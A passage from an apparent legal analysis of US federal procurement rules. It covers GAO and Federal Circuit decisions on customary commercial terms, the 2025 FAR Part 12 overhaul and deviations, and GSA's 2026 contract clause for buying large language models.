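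In *Orlans PC* (2022), the department had 17 responses to a request for information. By its count, seven recommended a flat fee for maintenance and four recommended itemized prices. But it had asked companies how the government should structure its prices, not how private customers structured theirs, so GAO held that the answers could not show what was customary. GAO also gave no weight to a daylong meeting with a company that reportedly paid its foreclosure lawyers only after title cleared, because the department had kept no record of the meeting. GAO sustained the protest and offered the department the usual choice.

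The department also argued that the mixed responses proved there was no customary practice. GAO rejected this because the research did not show it, and did not say what would follow if an agency did prove that no practice existed. Because the frontier AI market is so young, an agency might well argue that no custom has formed and that its clause is therefore not inconsistent with one. That argument is untested in these decisions, and an agency making it would at least have to ask private buyers and sellers about their contracts.

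### Whether practice toward governments counts

The Army wanted to pay for trash collection at Fort Polk, Louisiana, by the ton. The incumbent, Red River Waste Solutions, argued that private customers paid by the month or by the container, because a truck that makes a hundred stops costs about the same to run whether the bins are full or empty. The Army had looked at refuse contracts at three other bases, one of which paid by the ton. It had also asked industry for comments. Four of the seven responses suggested monthly pricing, and the other three did not comment. The Army also relied on a conversation between staff at another base and a sales representative in upstate New York.

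GAO's *Red River Waste Solutions, LP* (2016) found all of this inadequate and sustained the protest on pricing, though it rejected a separate complaint about estimated quantities. GAO reasoned that federal contracts are not generally part of the commercial marketplace. If they were, anything the government bought could count as commercial, and much of Part 12 would serve no purpose. The Army could do adequate research, obtain a waiver or drop the pricing term.

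GAO applied the same reasoning in *Orlans*, where the Department of Agriculture had used its foreclosure invoicing term for at least six years. A federal agency therefore cannot make a clause customary by using it repeatedly. For the same reason, a developer's agreement to let a federal body test its models is weak evidence that commercial customers get such access.

Whether state government contracts can show customary practice is less settled. In *Verizon Wireless*, GAO discounted the state contracts because GSA had not shown that they contained comparable clauses. *Orlans* cites that decision for the broader point that terms in state agency contracts are insufficient. Neither decision had to address a state contract containing exactly the clause in dispute. An agency would be unwise to rely on such a contract, since the FAR's definition of a commercial item is based on use by the public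 or nongovernmental entities.

An earlier decision was more favorable to the government. The Air Force wanted one contractor to support its C-20 and C-37 aircraft, military versions of Gulfstream business jets. Northrop Grumman objected to a 90-day handover period, five years of fixed prices per flying hour, and the lack of a clause adjusting prices for economic changes. It argued that 180 days was customary for a handover of this size, and that commercial contracts fixed prices for only a year before adjusting them.

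In *Northrop Grumman Technical Services, Inc.* (2012), GAO denied a protest against a 90-day handover period and fixed prices with no adjustment clause, so both terms stayed in the solicitation. The Air Force had consulted industry repeatedly, and no company had objected to 90 days. It had also reviewed six of its own support contracts, all of which had handover periods of 90 days or less and ran for at least five years without a price adjustment clause. GAO accepted this evidence and also noted that Part 12 itself favors fixed prices.

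This is hard to reconcile with *Red River*, where GAO accepted both the lack of objections and a set of government contracts as evidence. The best explanation is that the Air Force had much more evidence than a lack of objections. Most of the companies that answered its question about the handover said 90 days would be enough, and Northrop had said so itself. Four of the six contracts had also followed the commercial buying rules. Still, the later decisions state the principle more clearly, and an agency would be safer using other government contracts only to support evidence from private ones.

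### How many sellers must follow a practice

In 2022 the Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) set out to buy mobile devices and service nationwide. Verizon objected to 12 requirements, including one for signal readings and network information that it considered proprietary. Others imposed information security rules and excluded most commercial license terms.

The VA sent Verizon's objections to the two other large national carriers and asked what they provided to their customers. AT&T said it provided some of the 12. T-Mobile said it provided all of them to business customers, but only three to individuals. Verizon replied that T-Mobile had only about 10 percent of the business market, so its practice could not represent the whole market.

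In *Cellco Partnership dba Verizon Wireless* (2022), GAO denied the protest. All parties agreed that effectively only three large companies could provide the service. One offered everything in dispute and another offered some of it, and GAO did not require any particular market share. GAO distinguished *Red River*, where thousands of local companies collected trash and the Army had found only one that charged by the ton, more than 1,500 miles away.

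The parties also agreed that the VA should be compared with large business customers. A family buying four phones would not receive the same service as a corporation, and the VA was more like the corporation. For an AI purchase, the natural comparison would be with large companies that negotiate their own agreements, so the terms on a developer's public website would be weak evidence of what is customary.

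GAO has not set a minimum number of sellers, and none of these decisions sets a minimum number of buyers who must have agreed to a term. T-Mobile did not have to show how many customers received all 12 services. A practice can apparently be customary even if most sellers do not follow it, as long as the market is small and at least one major seller follows it.

A weakness in this reasoning is that GAO treated the commercial availability of the services as largely settling whether the requirements were customary. A company may sell an unusual service to a few clients who ask for it without that service becoming a customary term of sale. A developer fighting a testing clause could fairly argue that *Cellco* was about whether the VA could use commercial buying procedures at all, and that one rival's willingness to accept a term is weaker evidence of custom. But GAO described the dispute as one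 about customary practice and quoted the rules on contract terms, so an agency would certainly cite the decision.

### Who has to prove what

The protester has to present evidence first. In *Orlans*, GAO explained that it will reject a bare claim that a term is not customary, and listed several protests that had failed for that reason. Blue Origin Florida, for example, had offered no commercial contracts, standard terms or declarations to support its claim. Verizon lost one argument in its otherwise successful 2012 protest for the same reason. It said legal restrictions prevented it from sharing some performance data but did not identify the data or the restrictions.

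A company that knows its business can provide the necessary evidence without much difficulty. Orlans did so with a sworn declaration from an employee who had worked there for 15 years and could explain how billing practices had changed. A frontier developer could submit its own contracts with large customers. It would probably not have to make them public, since GAO decided several of these protests under protective orders and released redacted decisions.

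Once the protester has made a specific claim with some support, the agency must answer it. GAO then decides whether the agency's conclusion was reasonable on the record, which is easier than determining what the market actually does. Whether a term survives can therefore depend on how well the agency documented its research. The agency can do that research after the protest is filed. The VA sent its second round of questions after Verizon had filed, and GAO accepted the answers because Verizon had no evidence against them.

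### Who can protest, and when

Only an interested party can file a bid protest. In *CGI Federal*, Moore defined an interested party as an actual or prospective bidder with a direct economic interest in the award. This excludes safety organizations that think a clause is too weak and trade associations that think it is too strong. If every eligible seller accepts an unusual term, nobody else can file a protest to enforce the limit.

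A company can challenge terms it thinks are unlawful without bidding on them. CGI never bid, but it kept its right to sue because it protested to GAO before bidding closed and went to court within three business days of losing there. The government argued that CGI had suffered no competitive injury because the payment terms hurt every bidder equally. The court rejected that argument, which matters for AI clauses because they would usually apply to every developer in a competition. The court contrasted CGI with a company in an earlier case that waited nearly three months to sue after an agency denied its protest. That company lost its standing because the agency had awarded the contract by then.

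A seller must normally protest a visible flaw in a solicitation to GAO before proposals are due. If the agency adds the flawed term by amendment, the seller has until the next closing date. Verizon got more time in 2012 because GSA's solicitation invited sellers to take exception to its terms. Verizon did so in its quotation, and after GSA refused, it had until the next closing date to protest.

A developer that submits an offer without protesting a clause, and then signs the contract, can usually no longer object to that clause, which is now part of the contract.

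Competitors can also object when an agency relaxes a term for a rival. The security company Diebold objected in 2011 after an agency reduced ADT's liability at ADT's request during negotiations. According to the decision reproduced by Wifcon, GAO held that the agency should have amended the solicitation and let every bidder respond to the easier terms. An agency running a competition therefore could not drop a demanding safety clause for the one developer that refused it without offering the same change to the others.

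Winning a protest may only delay a term that isn't customary, because the agency can then obtain a waiver. In January 2023 the Defense Logistics Agency amended a solicitation for construction supplies to require contractors to pass on discounts for prompt payment and to bar them from charging for markups by their affiliates. SupplyCore protested, and the agency withdrew the amendment. It then obtained a waiver and put the same terms back. SupplyCore and a second company protested again, and the agency conceded that the terms were not customary. GAO's *SupplyCore, Inc.; Noble Supply & Logistics, LLC* (2023) denied those protests in June because the waiver was reasonable.

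### A market with few frontier developers

Suppose three developers sell models that could meet an agency's needs, and one of them gives its large business customers a contractual right to test each new model before release. The agency could argue, on the reasoning in *Cellco*, that T2 is customary even if the other two developers have never agreed to such a term. Its argument would be stronger if one of them offered something similar. The objecting developer could not defeat the argument just by showing that it had a larger market share.

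The agency would also have to get its evidence from interested parties, by asking developers about their private contracts as the VA asked the carriers. A developer that already offers early testing has a reason to confirm the practice, especially if the clause would inconvenience a rival. Verizon made a similar complaint about its competitors' answers, but GAO refused to discount those answers without contrary evidence. A developer in Verizon's position would normally not know enough about its rivals' contracts to provide that evidence.

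A small market also makes enforcement less likely, because a seller must be willing to protest against a customer it hopes to keep. Among thousands of trash companies, one will probably object to a bad pricing term, but three or four AI developers may each prefer to negotiate privately. If the government signs a government-wide deal with a single developer, its rivals may have no reason to challenge the terms. An agency could then use an unusual clause for years without GAO or a court deciding whether it was customary.

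### Which reasoning survives without FAR 12.302(c)

These decisions applied the codified FAR, and most relied on the waiver rule that the model text has replaced. The table shows which rules supported each decision's reasoning on customary terms.

| Case | Decided by | Result on the disputed terms | Main rules applied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smelkinson Sysco, 1999 | GAO | Sustained | FAR 12.302, on market research and waivers |
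| Northrop Grumman, 2012 | GAO | Denied | FAR 12.301(a)(2) and 10.002(b) |
| Verizon Wireless, 2012 | GAO | Sustained on four clauses | FAR 12.301(a)(2), 10.002(b) and 12.302(c) |
| CGI Federal, 2015 | Moore, for the Federal Circuit | Terms violated Part 12 | FAR 12.302(c), after quoting section 3307 |
| Red River, 2016 | GAO | Sustained on pricing | FAR 12.301(a)(2), 10.002(b), 12.302(c) and the definition of a commercial item |
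| Orlans, 2022 | GAO | Sustained | FAR 12.301(a), 10.002(b) and 12.302(c) |
| Cellco, 2022 | GAO | Denied | FAR 12.301(a), 10.002(b), 12.302(c) and the definitions of commercial products and services |
| SupplyCore, 2023 | GAO | Denied | FAR 12.302(c) |

None of these cases rests on the statute alone. *CGI Federal* comes closest, because Moore quoted section 3307's qualified limit on unlisted clauses, but the court found the violation under the stricter 12.302(c). A protester who could not rely on 12.302(c) could still argue that a clause is not on the list and that the agency could practicably do without it. The protester would then be asking a tribunal to decide what "practicable" means, which none of these decisions does.

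The rules about evidence are more durable, because Congress requires market research and the rule against treating federal contracts as commercial practice follows from what a commercial item is. Both rules should still matter whenever an agency must show that a term is customary. The holding that an order is a contract rests on the FAR's general definitions, so it does not depend on the waiver rule either.

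GAO has already applied the rewritten FAR in a protest over the National Science Foundation's plan to combine several communications contracts, as described in Fox Rothschild's *RFO Consolidation Limitations Do Not Apply to BPAs, Says GAO* (2026). The case concerned the rules on consolidating purchases, so it does not show how GAO would treat an unusual clause.

A bidder can also argue, without relying on Part 12, that a solicitation restricts competition more than the agency's needs require, which the Competition in Contracting Act of 1984 prohibits. Northrop Grumman made this argument alongside its claim about commercial practice. GAO required the Air Force to show that its requirements were reasonably necessary, and the Air Force did. A developer that lost the argument about custom could still make an agency justify a testing clause this way, but the agency would only have to show that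 the clause met its own needs, regardless of what private buyers do.

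## How the 2025 rewrite changed the rule on added clauses

FAR 12.302(c), the rule behind most of those protest decisions, no longer governs added clauses at agencies that have adopted the new Part 12. In the model text, *FAR Overhaul*, section 12.302 is a single sentence about subcontracts that refers to Part 44. The rule on added clauses is now in section 12.205, where a waiver is permission to drop or alter a standard clause. To add a clause that is not on the list, an agency needs a deviation, unless its own supplement already directs contracting officers to use the clause.

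### From the executive order to agency practice

President Trump signed Executive Order 14275, *Restoring Common Sense to Federal Procurement*, in April 2025. The Pentagon's *Class Deviation—Revolutionary Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) Overhaul Part 12* quotes the order's main policy, that the FAR "should only contain provisions required by statute or essential to sound ...". The second ground leaves room for AI terms that Congress never required. An official can argue, for example, that a testing clause belongs in the FAR because it is essential to sound procurement.

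On May 2, 2025, the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House's budget office, issued memorandum M-25-26, which gave agencies guidance on the overhaul. The FAR Council issued its own guidance the same day. Under that guidance, agencies were to issue their own class deviations within 30 days after the Council released model text, according to *Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) Class Deviation for FAR Parts 1 through 53*, a 2026 memorandum to Commerce Department buyers from Olivia Bradley, the department's senior procurement executive.

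The Council released the text for Part 12 on August 14, 2025. The next day, OMB's procurement policy office told agencies they could immediately start removing a third of the requirements from future contracts, according to Mondaq's *FAR Council Issues Rewrites to FAR Parts 8 and 12*. The office meant requirements that no statute or executive order imposed and that had little to do with results.

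Agencies adopted the rewrite more slowly than the guidance set out. The law firm Wilson Sonsini noted that agencies "should generally" issue deviations but did not have to, so practice could differ among agencies until the overhaul was complete. Commerce replaced 14 earlier memoranda with one deviation for the whole FAR and postponed start dates of December 15, 2025, to January 15, 2026. The Defense Department's new Part 12 took effect on February 1, 2026, more than five months after the Council posted the model. Which rule governed a contract from that winter therefore depends on both the contract's date and the agency's deviation.

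### What section 12.205 allows

The easiest way to depart from the standard terms is to tailor 52.212-4, the clause that contains the general terms. Under 12.205(b)(1)(ii), a contracting officer may change any part of it except the seven protected paragraphs "to reflect customary commercial practice". The section requires no approval, but it only allows changes that bring a paragraph closer to market practice. An officer who wants to move a paragraph further from market practice needs authority from elsewhere.

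The waiver is in 12.205(d)(1). It covers provisions and clauses "authorized for use" in commercial purchases, and an agency may waive or tailor one of them if it meets three conditions:

1. The clause does not implement a statute or executive order.
2. The contracting officer determines that its content is inconsistent with customary commercial practice.
3. The head of the contracting activity approves or, for a class of purchases, the senior procurement executive does.

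The second condition appears to refer to what a clause already contains. It applies equally to waiving a clause and to tailoring it, and when an agency waives a clause, the existing content is all there is to assess. This reading also fits section 3307, in which Congress provided waivers for listed clauses and not for additions. A lawyer used to the old rule might read the condition more broadly, as referring to new wording that the agency wants to insert. On that broader reading, a waiver would still be the way to add an unusual term.

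This waiver has little use within the FAR's own table, where only six of the 63 clauses are labeled "Other". It could matter more for AI terms in an agency supplement. If an agency adopts a safety clause there purely as policy, the clause arguably becomes one "authorized for use" in commercial purchases. The head of a contracting activity could then drop it from a particular contract because the market has no such term. The waiver would not apply to a clause that implements an executive order.

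Under 12.205(d)(2)(i), the contracting officer may not include "other provisions or clauses" unless the agency issues an individual or class deviation. "Other" presumably means anything outside 52.212-4, the table and the discretionary groups in 12.205(c), which cover contract types, options, data rights, construction and government property. Those groups do not include the FAR's parts on information technology and quality assurance, so an officer normally needs a deviation to use a standard clause from either part.

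The old FAR 12.301(a) allowed an unlisted clause if it was consistent with customary commercial practice. The rewritten paragraph does not mention customary practice. An unlisted clause now needs a deviation even if it is customary, unless the contracting officer can treat it as tailoring.

The difference between tailoring a clause and adding one therefore matters, but section 12.205 does not define it. If any new paragraph attached to 52.212-4 counted as tailoring, the ban on other clauses would hardly ever apply to a customary term. If tailoring meant only editing existing sentences, officers often could not match what private buyers do, which is the reason for allowing tailoring. A sensible reading falls between the two. An officer has a strong case that new wording is tailoring when it concerns a subject 52.212-4 already covers, such as acceptance or warranty, and a weaker case when it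 introduces a subject the clause does not mention.

### Two terms under the old and new rules

Suppose an agency is buying hosted access to a model and wants two terms that aren't on any list. The first would give it a credit on its bill when the service is down for too long. The second would guarantee that it never pays more than any other customer. Assume market research shows that only the first is customary.

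| Question | Codified FAR, 12.301 and 12.302 | Model text, 12.205 |
|---|---|---|
| Outage credit, written into the warranty paragraph of 52.212-4 | Allowed after market research | Allowed as tailoring |
| Outage credit, written as a separate clause | Allowed because it is customary | Deviation, unless a supplement directs the clause |
| Price guarantee, one contract | Waiver | Individual deviation, unless a supplement directs the clause |
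| Price guarantee, a class of contracts | Class waiver | Class deviation, unless a supplement directs the clause |
| Findings that Part 12 requires for the price guarantee | The customary practice, the need for the term, and why the customary practice does not meet the government's needs | None |
| Copy to an official outside the buying office | Not required by 12.302 | Required for class deviations |

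The new rule no longer lets an agency add a separate clause to the contract just because its terms are customary. It is also stricter about who decides, since the old rule let an agency leave the decision to a contracting officer's supervisor, as GSA did.

In other respects the new rule is looser. A request for a waiver had to describe the market's practice and explain why it would not meet the government's needs. Part 12 does not require this for a deviation, although Part 1 or the agency's own procedures may require a justification. The contracting officer also no longer has to concede in writing that the term is not customary, only that the clause is not on the list.

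After the 2025 rewrite, evidence about private contracts, which decided *Verizon Wireless* and *Orlans*, still matters in a protest when an agency claims to be tailoring 52.212-4. But once the agency has a valid deviation, proof that no private customer has a clause like the agency's does not show a breach of 12.205. The developer would have to challenge the deviation itself or rely on the statute.

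Class waivers and class deviations also leave more of a record than before. Under 12.205(d)(3), civilian agencies must send copies to the chair of the Civilian Agency Acquisition Council, and defense agencies must send them to the director of the Defense Acquisition Regulations System. Section 12.205 does not require anyone to publish them, and agencies do not have to send individual deviations to either official.

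### Who approves a deviation

The overhaul also changed Part 1, which contains the rules on deviations. According to Bradley, the main change is that a class deviation now needs the FAR Council's approval, unless an agency must issue it to carry out an executive or statutory direction specific to that agency. The codified Part 1 lets a civilian agency's head, or a delegate no lower than the head of a contracting activity, approve a class deviation after consulting the Civilian Agency Acquisition Council. It lets the agency head or a delegate approve a deviation for a single contract, and Bradley lists no change to that. The FAR Council updated the Part 1 model text on March 16, 2026, after Commerce's deviation took effect, so an agency should check the current wording before relying on her summary.

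For the first time, an agency that wants an unusual term across a class of commercial contracts generally needs consent from outside the agency. OMB's procurement policy office, the Defense Department, GSA and NASA make the Council's rules. Two of the government's largest buyers therefore help decide whether agencies, including themselves, may depart from the FAR.

The exception for agency-specific direction could matter a good deal for AI. If Congress ordered one department to test every model it buys, that department could probably issue a class deviation on its own authority. A general instruction to all agencies to buy trustworthy AI would be a weak basis for the exception, because it is not specific to any agency and does not require a particular clause. An order telling GSA to write AI terms for the whole government would be harder to classify, because it would direct one agency but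 affect the rest.

An agency can avoid the Council by seeking an individual deviation for each contract. This is realistic for a department with one large agreement for a frontier model, but it would be tedious for an agency that buys AI through hundreds of small orders. An official who repeatedly approved the same clause would also invite the objection that the agency was in effect using a class deviation.

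### Clauses in an agency supplement

Under 12.205(d)(2)(ii), an agency needs no deviation to add a clause that its supplement "directs" the contracting officer to include in commercial purchases. The clause does not have to be customary, but an optional clause, or one written only for custom development work, would not qualify.

The Defense Department's supplement shows how much room this leaves. Its main table, in the version in the Pentagon deviation, lists 32 clauses for commercial contracts. Six have "Other" as their source, and two cite the department's own information security standards. One of those two, 252.204-7021, covers requirements under the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification, which assesses how contractors protect sensitive information on their own systems. It is a much better precedent for an AI safety clause than anything labeled "Other" in the FAR's table, because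 it concerns how a company manages a risk inside its own business.

The old 12.301(f) also let an agency add its own clauses, but a clause based only on policy needed a senior official's approval. The new exception does not specify who must approve a clause, so the safeguards have to come from the procedure for changing a supplement. That procedure is normally a public rulemaking, but an agency can also change its supplement by class deviation, as GSA did with its 2026 clause for large language models.

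The supplement is therefore the most attractive route for an agency that expects to buy AI for years, because the agency does the work once and every contracting officer then includes the clause without asking anyone. An individual deviation would be quicker for a single buying office with an unusual need.

### The Defense Department's version

The department's own rule differs from the FAR's. Its section 212.205-71, which cites a 2016 statute as its basis, bars contracting officers from using unlisted FAR or DFARS clauses "unless required by the FAR or DFARS or consistent with customary commercial practices". Customary practice is therefore still a reason to allow a clause, much as it was under the old 12.301(a).

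It is unclear how the defense section, 212.205-71, fits with 12.205(d)(2), which the same deviation puts into force. The defense section could mean that a customary clause needs no deviation, or it could add a limit, so that an officer needs both a customary clause and a deviation. The FAR's exception applies only where a supplement directs the use of a clause, and allowing a customary clause does not direct its use. A cautious defense buyer would treat a customary term as tailoring where possible and otherwise get a deviation. The defense section also refers only to FAR and DFARS clauses, so it gives little support to a clause a contracting officer drafts from scratch.

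Defense buyers are also unlikely to avoid these limits by declaring a model noncommercial. If the department has bought an item under Part 12 before, the earlier contract counts as a determination that the item is commercial. An officer who disagrees must ask the head of the contracting activity for a review. Within 30 days, that official either confirms the earlier treatment or explains in writing why it was improper or no longer appropriate. The department may also treat products and services from nontraditional defense contractors, which may include some AI developers, as commercial even if they do not meet the usual definition.

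### The limits that statutes still impose

A deviation lets an agency depart from the FAR but not from a statute. Section 3307 of title 41 still limits commercial contracts, to the maximum extent practicable, to the clauses on the FAR's list, and the model text cites that section as part of its authority. An agency that adds an AI clause by deviation should therefore record why the listed clauses were not enough, even though 12.205 does not require such a finding.

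The statute also applies to clauses in agency supplements. These clauses are not on the FAR's list, and exempting them from the deviation requirement does not add them to it. A developer could argue that section 3307 forbids a supplement's AI clause if the agency could practicably do without it. However, agencies continued for years to use many of the defense clauses that the Section 809 Panel had criticized, which weakens that argument.

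Another statute, 41 U.S.C. 1707, requires public comment on any procurement policy, regulation, procedure or form that concerns the spending of appropriated funds and has either a significant effect outside the agency or a significant cost or administrative impact on contractors. The agency must publish the proposal in the Federal Register, allow at least 30 days for comment, and normally wait 60 days after publication before putting it into effect. An authorized official may waive these steps if urgent and compelling circumstances make them impracticable. The policy can then take effect only temporarily, and the agency must publish a notice and invite comments for 30 days.

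A term negotiated for one contract is unlikely to count as such a policy. A class deviation that required every AI vendor to open its models to testers probably would, because the cost to developers could be large. The document's label should not matter, since Congress defined the duty by the policy's effects. Bradley notes that the overhaul removed the FAR's subpart on public participation because it was not a statutory requirement. Section 1707 still applies because it is a statute.

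The comment period is probably a more useful check on an AI clause than the approval rules. Developers can explain what the clause would cost them, and outside experts who have no right to file a protest can say it is too weak. An agency that skips the comment period saves a few months but gives developers a procedural reason to challenge the clause.

### Which text is binding

The older Part 12 is still in the Code of Federal Regulations, and the government still updates the codified FAR. In March 2026, for example, the FAR Council's *Federal Acquisition Regulation* (2026) amended three FAR parts to change the trade agreement thresholds. But the Pentagon instructs its contracting officers to use the new Part 12 "in lieu of" the codified one until the department rescinds the deviation or the FAR incorporates the new text.

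Subpart 1.4 of the codified FAR allows agencies to deviate from it, and Commerce cites that subpart as authority for its own deviation. A contracting officer must follow 12.205 if the agency has adopted the model text, and 12.302(c) if it has not. A contract signed under the old rules keeps its clauses until the parties change them.

The model text also relies on the codified text for some definitions. Under the Pentagon's *DFARS Revolutionary FAR Overhaul Class Deviations*, buyers are to use the overhaul's definitions where they exist and the codified definitions for everything else. The codified definition of a clause is a term or condition that is used in contracts and applies after award. An officer therefore cannot avoid 12.205(d)(2) by calling a new requirement a "special term".

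A developer facing an AI clause might argue that the deviations are invalid because the government put them into effect without the comment period in section 1707. If that were right, the old rule would still apply, and the agency would have to prove that its clause was customary or obtain a waiver. The argument has some merit. The Council invited feedback while it rewrote the regulation, but its formal proposals did not appear in the Federal Register until 2026. The deviations also changed the terms for contractors across the government. OMB calls the deviations "temporary", and section 1707's procedure for temporary policies includes a published notice.

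However, the FAR has long allowed class deviations, and GAO has already applied the rewritten text in its decision on the National Science Foundation's communications contracts. A tribunal may well be reluctant to apply the old FAR to one contract when nearly every agency has stopped using it. A developer could reasonably include the argument in a protest but probably would not win on it alone.

The Council can also change the model text quickly. Executive Order 14402, on efficiency and accountability in contracting, appeared on April 30, 2026. On July 1, about a week after formal rulemaking on the overhaul had begun, the Council updated two parts of the model text to implement the order, according to the FAR Council's *FAR Overhaul Updates for Parts 16 and 52* (2026). A president who wanted an AI clause in commercial contracts government-wide could also issue an executive order, and the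 clause might be in the model text within a couple of months.

### The formal rulemaking

The Council is now turning the model text into permanent regulation through 12 proposed rules. It published the first four, including Part 1, on June 23, 2026. It published Part 12 on September 18, in FAR Case 2026-003, and by then had begun eight of the 12 rulemakings. In June, Wiley's *FAR Council Begins Rulemaking to Implement FAR Overhaul* (2026) reported that many people expected the final rules to take effect in 2026. Wiley's *FAR Council Issues Second Round of FAR Overhaul Proposed Rules* notes that the September proposals gave no effective date for the final rules.

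The final version of 12.205 may differ from the model text. In the June proposals, the Council revised some of the text that agencies had already adopted. It is also considering moving every clause to a new subpart, so clause numbers would begin with 52.4 instead of 52.2. An agency that drafts an AI clause now will probably have to correct its cross-references later. Each June proposal has a table showing which of its clauses belong in commercial contracts, so the Council will decide this clause by clause during the rulemaking.

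A clause that rests on policy alone would also face periodic review. Executive Order 14275 called for requirements without a statutory basis to expire four years after the final rule takes effect, unless the Council renews them. Under the milder section 1.109 that the Council proposed, it would periodically ask the public whether clauses not required by statute or executive order should expire, but each clause would stay in force until the Council removed it by rulemaking. OMB says these reviews will happen at least every four years. An AI safety clause that the Council added to the FAR on its own initiative would therefore have to be defended every few years, while one based on a statute or executive order would not.

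Federal News Network's *Industry, legal experts urge FAR Council to set standards for AI* (2026) reported on October 27 that companies and lawyers wanted the Council to address AI in procurement. It identified the lack of a rule for agencies that use AI to evaluate bids. Such a rule would not determine what an agency may require from the developer of a model it buys.

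## GSA's 2026 clause for large language models

In 2026 the General Services Administration (GSA) used its supplement to write AI terms for commercial contracts. Its clause, GSAR 552.239-7001, lets the government run its own tests on language models it buys, requires the seller to report weakened guardrails, and overrides conflicting terms in the seller's license. GSA published drafts on March 6 and June 17, then adopted the clause by class deviation, effective October 19. Most of the text concerns government data, including who owns it and whether a developer may train on it. The safety terms are shorter, and companies objected to them less than to the terms on data, open models and political neutrality.

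### The March draft

GSA released the first draft with its advance notice for Refresh 31, an update to the Schedule's standard terms, and gave companies two weeks to comment, according to JD Supra (2026). The draft, GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), required contracting officers to insert the clause in every solicitation and contract for "Artificial Intelligence capabilities". These included AI a contractor used to perform the work as well as AI it delivered.

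The draft let the government run its own benchmarks at any time on the system as deployed for government users. The tests could cover bias, truthfulness, safety, "unsolicited ideological content" and any other factor the government chose. The contractor had to supply tools for running the tests automatically but had no right to see the benchmarks. These counted as government data, which another paragraph barred contractors from using to train models. This protection is sensible because training on the test questions would make the scores useless. Like sample clause T1, the testing right covers the delivered system but not unreleased models or weights.

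The paragraph on replacing models came closest to T2. Before the contractor retired or replaced a model, it had to use reasonable effort to give the government access to the successor for at least 30 days for a major version, or 15 days for a minor one. An agency could test the successor in that time before relying on it. But the successor could already be on sale to everyone else, so the term would not help an agency that wanted to find dangers before release.

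The draft also required the contractor to give notice within seven days of identifying a change that materially increased bias or weakened "safety guardrails or behavioral constraints", and to explain the change, its purpose and how the contractor had evaluated it. This duty is useful but narrow, because a developer could release a much more capable model with the same guardrails and owe no notice under this paragraph, even if the guardrails were no longer adequate. A separate duty to report incidents within 72 hours used the definition of an incident in federal information security law, which covers events such as data breaches. That definition would not normally apply when a developer discovers in its own testing that a model could help with a serious attack.

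For safety, the most contentious term barred the AI system from refusing to produce outputs or analyses because of the "discretionary policies" of the contractor or the model's developer. GSA added that this did not require anyone to retrain the model or alter its weights. The term therefore presumably allowed refusals learned in training but prohibited those caused by a filter or usage rule that the developer enforced separately. The draft also required notice when guardrails weakened, even though it prohibited some of the guardrails that developers use to prevent misuse.

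GSA's draft gave the government a license to use an AI system for "any lawful Government purpose". This put into a standard clause nearly the same demand that had led to a public dispute shortly before. According to Burr & Forman's *GSA Releases Draft AI Clause Ahead of Upcoming MAS Refresh*, the Defense Department had reportedly insisted that Anthropic allow use of its model for "all lawful purposes", and the government had then ordered all federal agencies to stop using the company's technology.

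If the system performed badly, the government could suspend its use until the contractor fixed the problem. It could also request documentation, but only "existing commercial documentation or disclosures", under confidentiality protections. These included system cards (a developer's published summary of a model's abilities, limits and test results), known biases, testing methods, and whatever else the agency needed to evaluate the system's risks. A developer would not have had to write new reports, but it might have had to share much that it normally shows only to selected customers.

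GSA's draft also gave the AI clause an unusually high rank by treating it as part of the list of goods and services, which ranks first in 52.212-4. The clause therefore outranked nearly everything else in the contract. It also overrode any conflicting policy or commercial agreement of the contractor or a "service provider", meaning a company that supplies the AI system without signing the contract, such as a developer selling through a reseller.

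Two less noticed paragraphs affected how the terms could change later. One required the contractor to make commercial efforts to have its system implement, on request, any AI directive that OMB issued during the contract. That would have let the government introduce new requirements without negotiating each one. The other let the parties to an individual order agree to revise the paragraphs on data, refusals, successor access and guardrail notices, but not the one on assessments and suspension. An agency could have used it to negotiate earlier access to a new model, or a developer to remove the refusal term.

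### What changed in June and in the final clause

*GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026), by the law firm Wiley, covers all three versions and reports that GSA delayed the rollout and extended the comment period to April 3. GSA published the second draft in the Federal Register as *General Services Acquisition Regulation; Acquisition of Information and Communication Technology* (2026) and gave companies until August 3 to comment. GSA described the notice as a way to gather feedback before "future action", which might be a deviation, a formal rulemaking or both.

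The June draft covered only contracts in which a language model would process government data. The law firm Holland & Knight warned that the draft's requirements still reached developers, operators, integrators and service providers who had not signed the main contract (Letson, Fuentes and Delmare, 2026, *GSA Proposes Sweeping AI Data Safeguarding Rules for LLM Contractors*). PilieroMazza, another law firm, thought the obligations had become more detailed and enforceable for the companies still covered.

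GSA made several concessions on enforcement. Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) lists a trade secret exception to the documentation duty, a cap on the costs a contractor might owe after termination, and a requirement that the government give written notice and a chance to fix the problem before terminating for cause. But GSA kept the testing right, so the government could still run assessments without warning and keep its benchmarks secret (Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins, *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements*, 2026).

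The June text also kept the requirement that models be truthful and nonpartisan. According to Parker Poe (2026), the requirement applied to bias from training, fine-tuning, system prompts or other means. GSA held a listening session on July 14. Alston & Bird reports that officials there asked for specific changes that would protect the public's data while letting agencies adopt AI quickly.

More than 75 comments arrived over the summer. *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) describes the final clause and compares it with the June draft. The table compares the final clause's main terms on safety and enforcement with those from March.

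| Term | March draft | Final clause |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | AI delivered to the government or used by the contractor in its work | Language-model products the government buys, where government data is involved |
| Automated assessments | Bias, truthfulness, safety, ideological content and other factors | The same subjects |
| Notice of weaker guardrails | Within seven days | Within seven days |
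| Suspension of use | Until performance issues are resolved | At any time |
| Documentation | Existing commercial documentation, on request | Still available on request, including testing methods tied to the "unbiased AI principles" |
| Truthfulness and neutrality | Commercial efforts to ensure both | Reasonable efforts toward accuracy and objectivity; the ban on partisan judgments is gone |
| Decommissioning costs | Reasonable costs, with no cap | No more than 25 percent of the affected order |
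| Conflict with the seller's terms | The clause controls | The clause controls |

The change to suspension favors the government. Both drafts let the government suspend use of the model until the contractor had dealt with performance issues. The final wording drops that condition, so an agency worried about a new risk would not have to show that the model had performed badly. Suspension stops only the agency's own use of the model. It does not stop the developer from selling the model to others or require the developer to fix anything.

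The guardrail notice now covers any "material change that materially increases" bias, weakens guardrails or behavioral constraints, or degrades performance or truthfulness. GSA kept the seven-day period. According to *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, the contractor must also report a material violation of the clause within 72 hours. These duties overlap with sample clause F2 but are weaker on safety frameworks, because the guardrail notice would not apply if a developer dropped a commitment from its framework without changing the model.

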